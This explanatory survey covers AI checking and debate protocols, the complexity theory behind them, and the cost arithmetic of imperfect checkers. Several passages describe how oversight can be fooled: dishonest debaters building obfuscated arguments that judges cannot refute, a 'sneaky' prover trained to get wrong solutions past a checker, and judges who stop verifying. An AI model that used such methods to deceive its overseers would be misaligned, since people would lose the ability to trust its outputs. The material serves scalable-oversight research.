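# Using one language model to check another: reliability and cost

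## How one language model checks another

Before anyone relies on a language model's answer, a second model can check it. The first model, the generator, produces an answer, a piece of code or an action, and the second, the checker (many papers call it a verifier), assesses it. The two can be separate models or one model with two prompts. People build these systems because language models still make mistakes in fluent, confident prose, and there are far too few experts to read everything the models write. They hope that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. If so, even a checker that is weaker or cheaper than the generator should make the pair more reliable than the generator alone.

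The main ideas appeared within about five years. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two models argue over a question in front of a human judge. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* recounts that language models were then too weak to try this, so the first experiment used pictures of digits. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model as a verifier to score solutions to school arithmetic problems. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had models write out in plain sentences what was wrong with a summary. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, introduced cross-examination as a separate method, although *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) had already described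 a debate in which one side may question an earlier copy of the other.

### One task through the pipeline

In one problem from the data set that Cobbe and colleagues released, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each, and one drinks 5. The task is to find how many sodas remain. The solution in the paper starts with 36 sodas, works out 9 for the first three people and 8 for the next two, then adds 5 + 9 + 8 + 3 to get 25, which leaves 11. The final 3 should not be in the sum, because the other numbers already cover all six people. They drank 22 sodas, so 14 remain. A person wrote this solution, but language models make the same kind of mistake, so suppose that a generator returned it.

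The checker receives the problem and the solution, but no answer key. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies a set-up in which the checker writes out its reasoning and then gives a one-word verdict. A good checker redoes the sum, finds the stray 3 and answers "incorrect", while a poor one answers "correct" because the steps look tidy.

Whoever builds the system has to write a rule for what happens after the checker gives its verdict. The system can release the answer, ask the generator for a new one (resampling), send the old one back for revision, or pass the matter to a person. The rule also has to cover cases where the checker rejects every answer or gives no clear verdict. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) gave the generator up to ten tries and then kept the last answer, even if the checker had rejected it. That is reasonable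 in an experiment, which needs a score for every problem, but in a product it would mean overruling the checker on the tasks where it had rejected every answer. When the checker gives no clear verdict, Cohen and colleagues count that as a rejection, while Zhou and colleagues count it as half an acceptance.

The information given to the checker also matters. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes Rethlas, a proof-writing system he works on. Its generator keeps its notes between attempts, but its checker starts afresh each time and sees only the proof and the references, because authors tend to believe their own proofs and Liu thinks the same is true of models. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a generator asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws.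 For this reason, researchers distinguish self-checking from same-family checking, where the checker is a different model from the same family (such as a larger Llama model checking a smaller one), and from cross-family checking, where the models come from different families.

### The arrangements

The soda example shows the simplest arrangement, in which the checker accepts or rejects an answer. With resampling, the generator keeps generating new answers until the checker accepts one or the budget runs out.

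The checker can also choose the best of several answers. Cobbe and colleagues had the generator write 100 solutions to each problem, had the checker estimate how likely each was to be right, and returned the one with the highest score. This method always returns an answer, even if all 100 are wrong. With the smaller of their two models, results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then declined, probably because a large enough set contains wrong solutions that the checker scores highly.

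In critique and revise, the checker is a critic, which states what is wrong with an output instead of giving only a verdict. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a model that had to summarise the setting of a short story and placed it in a medieval kingdom. The critic pointed out that the setting is a video game, and the revised summary put the kingdom inside Minecraft. A critique can also go to a person grading the answer, which was the main use Saunders and colleagues had in mind. Rethlas sends the critique back to the generator and repeats the process until the checker's report lists no critical errors and no gaps. Some systems use a separate component for the rewriting. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes one such system, the research agent Aletheia, as a generator, a verifier and a reviser working in turns.

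In cross-examination, the checker sends the generator follow-up questions and looks for answers that contradict the first claim. In one example from Cohen and colleagues, a model first names Hera as the Greek god of marriage, but the same model answers Hymenaeus when the checker sends it that question directly. The method needs no reference work, but it may well miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

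In debate, two models argue for their answers before a judge, who is usually weaker than they are. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, both models see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge picks a winner. For example, if the question is where to go on vacation, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to follow only the line of argument the debaters picked out, without having to think of passports independently. Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call an empirical matter. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes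 it.

Developers can also use a checker earlier, while they are training the generator. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a small checker to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger model in two roles. The "helpful" role rewarded correct solutions that the checker rated as correct, and the "sneaky" role rewarded incorrect solutions that the checker rated as correct. They then trained the checker on a mixture of both and repeated the cycle. Their goal was legibility, meaning reasoning that a weaker model or a person can check. Shao and colleagues likewise used a checker's score as the reward for a generator of proofs. A generator trained this way can run without a checker, though for the hardest problems Shao and colleagues had the finished model check each candidate proof 64 times.

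### Two meanings of "adversarial"

People call a checker adversarial for two different reasons. Sometimes they are describing only its instructions. Cohen and colleagues told GPT-3, as the examiner, to ask questions that would prove the claim wrong, but gave ChatGPT a neutral prompt to verify the claim. Both methods count as cross-examination, but only the GPT-3 prompt is adversarial. Adding such an instruction costs nothing and doesn't change the model.

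When developers train models to debate as Irving and colleagues propose, each debater's reward is its chance of winning, and whatever one side gains the other loses. Training then strengthens any habit that wins. The debaters should get better at finding real flaws if the judge can tell them from made-up ones. Otherwise, they will learn to make flaws up, and changing the prompt will not reliably undo that habit.

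A checker can also invent faults even when it isn't rewarded for finding them. Shao and colleagues rewarded their checker for giving a proof the same score as human experts had. They realised that it could correctly give a bad proof a low score and receive the full reward, yet still cite errors that weren't there. So they trained a second checker to review the first one's objections. OSVerify, a proof-checking system that Liu describes, works in much the same way. One agent proposes as many errors as it can, and another rejects the false alarms.

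### Models, tests and proof checkers

The word "verifier" also covers programs that aren't language models. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) lists four kinds of verifier: an exact comparison with a reference answer, a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, the running of code against test cases, and a language model that replies yes or no. That language model is given the right answer, which makes its job far easier than checking without it.

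A unit test runs a piece of code on a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one. A proof checker such as Lean takes a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if a small trusted program, the kernel, can confirm every step. Neither result depends on how persuasive the answer sounds. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a project in which one language model wrote a proof and another translated it into Lean, and credits the kernel with a guarantee that neither model could offer alone. *Turing Agent* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that Danus, a larger system related to Rethlas, accepts intermediate claims based on a language model's review rather than a formal proof. Liu, who helped build Danus, lists among its limitations that it occasionally accepts a false claim.

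A weakness of mechanical checks is that they only check what somebody wrote down. In the soda problem, comparing final answers with the written solution passes 11 and fails 14, the right answer. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent of their problems contain errors this serious. Lean checks whether a formal statement follows, but a person still has to make sure that the statement means the same as the theorem in English. Liu mentions a dispute over this point concerning a Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI released in September 2026. A summary or a piece of advice has no unit test or formal statement, so either a model or a person checks it, or it goes unchecked.

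### Counting a checker's mistakes

Suppose a generator answers 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. The checker accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right answers | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, here 9 of 30, or 30%. The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects, 7 of 70, or 10%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, 63 of 72, or 87.5%. Without the checker, the generator was right 70% of the time, so checking adds 17.5 percentage points. Lu and colleagues call this difference the verifier gain.

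The numbers are made up, and real checkers can do much worse. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), the checking set-up with the model Mistral-7B accepted about 71% of the wrong answers.

Papers name these quantities inconsistently. Zhou and colleagues report a true positive rate (90% in the table) and a true negative rate (70%), which are 100% minus the false negative and false positive rates. Cohen and colleagues use "precision" for the share of *rejected* claims that are wrong (21 of 28, or 75%, in the table) instead of the share of accepted claims that are right, so their precision can't be compared directly with the precision other papers report.

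Which mistake is worse depends on the use. For mathematical proofs, Liu wants a checker to catch as many wrong proofs as possible while rejecting only a small share of the right ones, at most 5% in the tests he reports. The checker in the table would not meet that standard.

The table also leaves out the reason for a verdict. A checker that rejected the soda solution for the stated reason that 3 times 12 is 35 would get full credit for the rejection. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades separately whether a model calls a solution flawed and whether it names the flaw that human experts found. A wrong reason hardly matters for any single answer if the checker only accepts or rejects, but it matters a great deal in critique and revise, because the generator will try to repair a step that was correct.

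### What checking costs

Checking an answer takes extra computation. The checker has to read the task and the answer, it often writes out long reasoning, and each rejection can make the generator run again. In the most extreme case measured in *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a single check on a single output multiplied the cost by 53.2. *The Verifier Tax* (2026), whose title has become a name for this overhead, reports that software agents with a checker use 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as those without one.

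Checking also takes time. Ro and colleagues saw delays grow by a factor of up to 28.9. In a job with many steps, each step may have to wait until the checker has finished with the previous one. Their system starts later steps before the check finishes and rolls them back if the checker's revision changes the output too much.

The checker also rejects 7 of the 70 right answers in the table. If the system can try again, it must make another attempt for each one. If it can't, the user gets no answer, even though the system had produced a right one. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers reject right answers more often on hard problems, where there are fewer right answers to begin with.

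Fourth, checking takes up people's attention. If the rule sends every rejected answer to a person, someone has to read 28 out of every 100 answers, and a quarter of those 28 are correct. In 2018, Irving and colleagues already listed human time as expensive, and suggested training a model to predict the judge's verdicts so that people would need to judge only some of the debates. Liu writes that checking has become the expensive step in mathematics, because papers can appear much faster than anyone can referee them.

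## Theory of when checking is easier than producing

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, makes precise the idea that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Take six towns, A to F, and eight roads: A–B, A–D, A–E, B–C, B–F, C–D, C–E and D–F. A traveller wants a round trip that visits every town exactly once, which mathematicians call a Hamiltonian cycle. Someone proposes A, D, F, B, C, E and back to A. To check this, the traveller confirms that each town appears once and looks up the six roads the trip uses, all of which are on the list.

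Finding the trip is harder. With six towns, there are only 60 possible round trips, so the traveller could try them all. With twenty, there are about 60 quadrillion, while checking a proposed trip takes only 20 lookups. Some methods are faster than trying every trip, but the worst-case running time of every known method that works on all maps grows exponentially with the number of towns.

A yes-or-no question belongs to the class P if a computer can answer it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. It belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this map have a Hamiltonian cycle?" is in NP because the cycle is the proof. Everything in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ (P ≠ NP). If they are right, no polynomial-time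 method can find Hamiltonian cycles on all maps that have them.

Nobody has proved P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find, and a proof seems far off. One route would be to show that some problem in NP needs circuits (networks of simple logic gates) that grow faster than any polynomial in the input length n. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best lower bound so far for a specific problem in NP is about 5n gates. Even a proof would concern only the worst case, and the cases that arise in practice might be easy.

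Many questions people ask language models aren't problems of this kind. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes computational, factual and aesthetic gaps between generating and verifying. Only the computational gap rests on P and NP. (The paper calls generating "provably harder" for many problems, but for problems in NP that holds only if P ≠ NP.) A factual gap is the difference between recalling that Paris is the capital of France and recognising it when asked, and an aesthetic gap is the difference between admiring Shakespeare and writing like him. A proposed round trip contains the information needed to check it, but the word "Paris" doesn't, so a checker with no reference work has to rely on its memory. Complexity theory therefore gives no reason to expect the checker to do better than the generator on facts.

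### Where the advantage disappears

One missing road is enough to refute a proposed round trip. But nobody knows a general form of short proof that a map has no round trip at all, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

Code has the same asymmetry. A single input that crashes a program proves that it has a bug, while a long search that finds no such input proves very little. When a critic reports a flaw, the reader can check that flaw directly, but to confirm a report of no flaws, the reader would have to repeat the critic's search.

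The advantage can also reverse when a question has many acceptable answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) begins with questions that have exactly one right answer. Anyone who can produce that answer can check a proposed one by comparing the two, so checking can't be much harder than producing. But someone who can only check may have to go through the candidates one by one to find the right one, and the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

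As the share of acceptable answers grows, producing one gets easier. If one in ten possible answers is acceptable, drawing at random and checking each draw takes ten tries on average. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts: a bigger board is easier to hit, but drawing its exact boundary can still be hard. Their example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Anyone can produce two graphs that are *not* isomorphic by drawing one with three lines and one with four. Judging an arbitrary pair can be much harder, since n points allow n! relabellings. (Chandak and colleagues call this NP-hard, which is more than anyone has shown, though no polynomial-time method is known either.)

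A task can have many right answers and still be easy to check. Half of all whole numbers are odd, for example, and the last digit shows whether a given number is one of them. Plans, summaries and essays are harder to judge because they have many acceptable versions and no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable. A generator can stick to clearly acceptable answers, but the checker has to judge whatever it receives, and training a generator to get past the checker can push it toward borderline answers.

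Chandak and colleagues also distinguish verifying an answer from picking the right one out of a list. A perfect verifier can always pick the right answer by testing each item, but being able to pick doesn't imply being able to verify, because picking relies on the guarantee that the list contains a right answer. A checker that is good at choosing the best of several answers may therefore do badly when it has to accept or reject a single one.

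### What a checker gains by asking questions

Suppose that two graphs have the same number of points and lines, and a powerful but untrusted prover claims that they are not isomorphic. Nobody knows how to write a short proof of this for every such pair. A weak verifier can still test the claim, using a standard textbook method:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
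2. The verifier relabels its points at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which graph it came from.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful prover can always tell which one the shuffled copy came from. If they are isomorphic, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A prover that falsely claims they are not isomorphic passes 20 rounds with a probability of 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million, and the verifier never has to compare the graphs.

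*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an interactive proof as an exchange after which the verifier accepts a true statement and, with high probability, rejects a false one. A 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that a polynomial-time verifier questioning a prover with unlimited computing power can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

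The theorem requires a full mathematical description of the computation, which human judgement lacks. One can ask a lawyer whether a clause is clear, but nobody can write down the formula behind the answer. Complexity theorists call such a source of answers an oracle. The proof of IP = PSPACE doesn't carry over to computations that consult an oracle, but the corresponding result for debate does. According to Chen and colleagues, this is why researchers turned to two competing provers.

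Chen and colleagues show that one prover can be enough if the computation is robust, meaning that the result stays the same even when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The verifier can then spot-check the answers. One of their protocols, which assumes a prover with limited computing power, needs on the order of 1/ε questions, so a result that survives errors in 1% of the judgements needs some constant multiple of a hundred questions. If the result depends on every judgement, the verifier has to check them all.

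### Debate with unlimited debaters

Irving and colleagues modelled the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and worked out which questions it could decide with help from debaters. Each extra turn in the debate adds a quantifier, alternating between "there is a move" and "for every reply".

| Set-up | The answer to question q is "yes" if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The judge works alone | H accepts q | P |
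| One model proposes x | H accepts q with some x | NP |
| A second model replies with y | there is an x that H accepts whatever y is | Σ₂P |
| The models alternate for polynomially many turns | the first model can make H accept whatever the second one says | PSPACE |

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are 6. She has to support the total with a count for each half. She gives 4 for the numbers 1 to 8, which is right, and 3 for 9 to 16, where there are only 2 (11 and 13). Bob challenges the count for 9 to 16. Alice then gives 1 for 9 to 12 and 2 for 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the count for 13 to 16. She gives 1 for 13 and 14, and 1 for 15 and 16. Bob challenges the last pair, so Alice has to call one of them a prime, and she chooses 15. Alice loses because the judge can divide 15 by 3 and see that it isn't prime.

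Each round halves the range, so a debate about the primes up to 2^100 takes about 100 rounds. The judge only has to check that the halves add up and test one number at the end.

The theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. Bob wins because he knows the true count for each half in every round. For numbers up to 2^100, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2^50 steps to find the count. They present the complexity classes as "analogies only" and don't expect trainable models to reach all of PSPACE.

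The judge may also need to read very little. In a protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit, and Bob points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and Alice's values for that gate's output and two inputs. For a circuit with 2^20 gates, about a million, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 for the pointer and 3 for the values.

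### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people played the debaters and the judge. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is easy to prove composite but extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, splits the range of possible factors at some number X, and asserts that there are none below X and none above. The honest debater knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but anyone who could reliably identify which one as the ranges shrank could factor the number. The honest debater can therefore say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can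 say the same about the honest side's correct proof.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would defeat debate, because the two sides' arguments look so different. They were more worried by their physics questions, which were about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They thought a debater could build dishonest arguments for all of these that a judge couldn't tell from honest ones. The debater picks a relevant subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the main answer is wrong, asserts it, and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer.

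Spot checks don't help much. If one of 1,000 steps is false and the judge checks ten at random, the judge has a 1% chance of finding it. The honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of them had around 30 steps each when less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano argue that the honest debater may fail to persuade the judge that the other side's argument is suspicious. An expert's suspicion may come from having worked through many similar problems, and there may be no way to turn it into steps that a layperson can check.

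They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could have verified with that power. This shrinks the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may flip coins and occasionally be wrong. They had hoped for more than PSPACE, because debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP when the debaters have unlimited computing power.

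### Debate with limited debaters

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having one debater write out the whole argument. The other debater points to a single step, and the judge rules on that step alone. Because every step is already written out, a debater can't hide a flaw that only a huge search could find. The honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to carry out the argument once, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

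Human judges disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover judgements that are probabilities. In their example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in the study's method. If the opponent disputes this prediction, human raters look at the study, and the first model wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

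This version also requires that small changes in the individual judgements don't add up to a large change in the final answer. A constant K measures how sensitive the answer is to such changes, and the number of human judgements needed grows with K². That number doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but with K = 1, the constants printed in the protocol give about 20 million samples of human judgement for one disputed step. The theorem describes how the number grows, and it would be a mistake to use it to estimate how many judgements are needed in practice.

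The result assumes that both debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that the argument exists in full, in steps that people could check if they had enough time. The essay *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that writing out the full argument may be impossible, because reasoning that is short in a form a model can judge may become far too long once every step has to make sense to a person. Splitting the argument into subclaims and exploring only some of them would avoid writing it all out, but it brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

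*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the splitting but changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can locate a flaw, Bob wins.

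In the RSA-2048 case, with a well-chosen X, Bob could give each assertion a probability of one half. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so on average she gains nothing by disputing his numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does.

However, Bob can also defeat a correct argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. The theorem therefore guarantees that an honest Alice wins only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't greatly change the main claim's probability. A chain of 100 independent steps that must all hold is unstable, because lowering each step's probability from 100% to 99% lowers the conclusion's probability to about 37%. The protocol rejects such arguments even when they are correct.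 A dishonest Alice loses on average whether or not her argument is stable, so instability causes false rejections but not false acceptances.

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability in terms of conditional instead of marginal probability.

### Recognising answers without being able to find them

The debate theorems concern idealised machines. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove something about language models themselves, namely that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones while almost never producing a right one. They study reward models, which score answers. Any language model can act as one if you compare the probability it gives an answer with the probability that a reference model gives it, usually the same model before training.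 The score of an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π is the model's probability, π_ref is the reference model's, and β is a fixed positive number. The model counts as a verifier with margin δ if every right answer scores at least δ higher than every wrong one.

One can construct such a verifier on paper by multiplying the reference model's probability of every right answer by e^(δ/β), then rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Every right answer then scores exactly δ more than every wrong one, but the chance of producing a right answer grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ equals β, a chance of one in a billion becomes about 2.7 in a billion.

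Razin and colleagues call a model an efficient generator if its chance of producing a right answer shrinks no faster than polynomially as prompts get longer, so that a reasonable number of tries will find one. Their theorem implies that a model can be a perfect verifier without being an efficient generator. This shows only that such models exist, and ordinary training might never produce one.

Researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small open model with about a billion parameters, on graphs that each came with one ordering of the points that formed a Hamiltonian cycle and one that didn't. On new graphs, the model scored the real cycle higher in 99.3% of cases. When it had to produce a cycle, it failed on every graph, including the ones it had trained on.

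This is good evidence that a language model can learn to check what it can't produce, at least where a simple, exact check exists. But in each comparison one of the two orderings was guaranteed to be right, so the model had the easier task of picking from a list.

### A judge that makes mistakes

Someone who looked up the lines one by one would have been right every time, whereas Pythia-1B was wrong in about 7 cases in 1,000. The theorems about interactive proofs and debate all assume a judge that carries out its part exactly. Where they include human judgement, they treat it as the standard of what is correct. A language model used as a checker fits neither assumption. Its verdict on a step can change with the wording, and none of the theorems gives its error rate.

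Debate is especially vulnerable to a judge's mistaken beliefs, because the judge rules on a single step and the debaters' choices determine which one. Alice lost the argument about primes because the judge knew that 15 isn't prime. If the judge believed that 91 is prime (it is 7 times 13), she could include 91 in her count, making it one too high, and still win. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed as an open question whether debate can work when the judge's source of answers is wrong about some questions.

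The theorems also assume that the judge examines the disputed step. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. In two of them, the judge checked far less often after seeing a critic's response, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself instead of a claim to verify.

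## The arithmetic of an imperfect checker

We can extend the calculations in the earlier table of 100 answers to any generator and checker by replacing its numbers with letters. Let a be the generator's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and f the false acceptance rate. Let g be the cost of generating one answer and v the cost of checking it.

An answer can pass because it is right and the checker accepts it, which has probability at, or because it is wrong and the checker accepts it anyway, which has probability (1 − a)f. So:

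- acceptance rate = at + (1 − a)f
- precision = at / (at + (1 − a)f)
- verifier gain = precision − a
- cost per accepted answer = (g + v) / (at + (1 − a)f)

The last formula assumes that the system keeps generating answers until one passes. If the checker accepts 72% of answers, that takes about 1.4 tries on average, and each try adds the cost of generating and checking an answer.

Take t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, as in the earlier table, and suppose a check costs 40% as much as an answer (g = 1, v = 0.4). Here is the same checker with three different generators:

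| | a = 0.1 | a = 0.7 | a = 0.95 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acceptance rate | 36% | 72% | 87% |
| Precision | 25% | 87.5% | 98.3% |
| Verifier gain (points) | 15 | 17.5 | 3.3 |
| Share of rejected answers that are right | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| Cost per accepted answer | 3.89 | 1.94 | 1.61 |

Precision is quicker to calculate using odds. The checker multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 3 here. For a generator with a = 0.7, the odds rise from 7 to 3 to 21 to 3. At a = 0.95, they rise from 19 to 1 to 57 to 1. This removes about two thirds of the errors, but only five answers in a hundred were wrong to begin with. At that accuracy, 73% of the answers the checker rejects are right, so a person reviewing them would mostly be reading good ones.

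The gain equals a(1 − a)(t − f) / (at + (1 − a)f). It is positive only if t is larger than f, so a checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often adds nothing, however strict it is. The gain shrinks to zero as the generator's accuracy, a, approaches 0 or 1. With this checker, it peaks at about 27 points, when the generator is right about 37% of the time.

For a given generator, precision depends only on the ratio t/f, so even a checker that rejects most right answers can be useful if retries are cheap. A checker that accepts 30% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones has a ratio of 10. With the a = 0.7 generator, 95.9% of the answers it accepts are right, but each accepted answer costs 6.4 instead of 1.94. Many checkers give a score, and the passing mark determines t and f. The ROC curve plots t against f for every possible mark. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025)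 proves that the curve's shape determines how accurate resampling and best-of-several selection are on any given problem, and that resampling is more accurate than best-of-several selection for the same amount of computation.

### When a single check pays

When a system can't try again, precision doesn't tell you whether a check is worth having, because it leaves out what the mistakes cost. Let L be the loss avoided by stopping a wrong answer and R the cost of stopping a right one, in the same units as g. The check stops a wrong answer with probability (1 − a)(1 − f), stops a right one with probability a(1 − t), and costs v every time. It pays when

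(1 − a)(1 − f)L > v + a(1 − t)R

The generating cost g drops out because the system has already incurred it. Let R = 1, so that stopping a right answer costs as much as generating a new one. At a = 0.7, the condition is 0.21L > 0.47, so L must exceed about 2.2. At a = 0.95, it is 0.035L > 0.495, so L must exceed about 14. At a = 0.99, L must exceed about 71.

Those thresholds are easy to meet when an answer costs a fraction of a cent and a mistake costs real money. But in such cases R is usually above 1 too. If a wrongly stopped answer means a lost customer or an hour of somebody's time, v hardly matters, and the value of checking depends on how L compares with R. At a = 0.7, the check is worth running if L is more than a third of R. At a = 0.95, L has to be at least 2.7 times R.

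Many benchmarks count only successes, which can hide this trade-off. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examines a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. With one attempt per issue, the agent solved 32.5%. When a language model scored each patch and the system dropped those below 0.5, the figure fell to 25.1%, so the checker must have rejected more than a fifth of the working patches. The benchmark doesn't count the broken patches that the checker also stopped, so L is in effect 0, and on that scoring no checker could have been worth using with a single attempt.

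### Why averages mislead when the system tries again

The precision formula uses one value of a for every problem, which makes it misleading when problems differ in difficulty. If the generator gets an easy problem right 90% of the time and a hard one right 10% of the time, its average accuracy is 50%, and with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 the formula gives a precision of 75%. In a test with 100 answers to each problem, the checker would accept 84 answers to the easy problem, 81 of them right, and 36 to the hard one, 9 of them right. In total, 90 of the 120 accepted answers would be right, which matches the formula's 75%.

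If the system resamples until the checker accepts an answer, each problem gets exactly one accepted answer. That answer is right with probability 81/84 (96%) on the easy problem and 9/36 (25%) on the hard one, an average of 61%.

The pooled 75% gave the easy problem more than twice the weight of the hard one, because more than twice as many of its answers passed. Resampling weights the two equally, because it keeps trying the hard problem until an answer passes, and that answer is wrong three times out of four. The average cost per accepted answer is also higher than the pooled formula suggests, at 2.78 instead of 2.33.

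Lu and colleagues state that the accuracy of endless resampling converges to the checker's precision. This is true for each problem separately, but not for precision pooled over a whole data set. In the example, the pooled verifier gain is 25 points, but the real improvement is 11. In their experiments, verifier gain tracked the real improvement better with ten attempts than with three, so it seems a reasonable way to rank pairs of models. Using it to predict how much a particular system will improve is riskier.

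Real data sets are often as lopsided as the example. According to Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was tested on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark and solves an average one 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

The checker's error rates can also vary with difficulty. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Iyengar used the judges' average error rates to predict how much a majority vote of nine judge calls would add over a single call when the generator wrote 16 answers. The predicted gain was 7.3 points, but the real gain was 3.3. Using each question's own error rates gave the correct prediction.

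### The limit on resampling

The argument that false acceptances limit what resampling can do comes from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Each exercise comes with a few unit tests, which served as the checker. Extended versions of the sets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests, which determined whether a solution was correct. Each model wrote at least 200 solutions per exercise on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

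One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a function that picked them out but also turned each one into a whole number. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the function passed.

Generating more solutions doesn't help the tests catch a function like that. If a weak model's precision is below a strong model's accuracy on one try, the weak model can't catch up, however many attempts it gets. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models couldn't catch up with GPT-4o, the strongest in their study, for this reason. Poor tests caused much of the problem. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ exercises they used, and on 128 of the 321 from MBPP+, fewer than 90% of the solutions that passed the original tests were correct.

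They then asked how many attempts a system should make. A correct solution earned 1 point, no solution earned 0, and a wrong solution that passed the tests lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. Even when they ignored the cost of computation, the best number of attempts was often under ten. With a 4-point penalty, it was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

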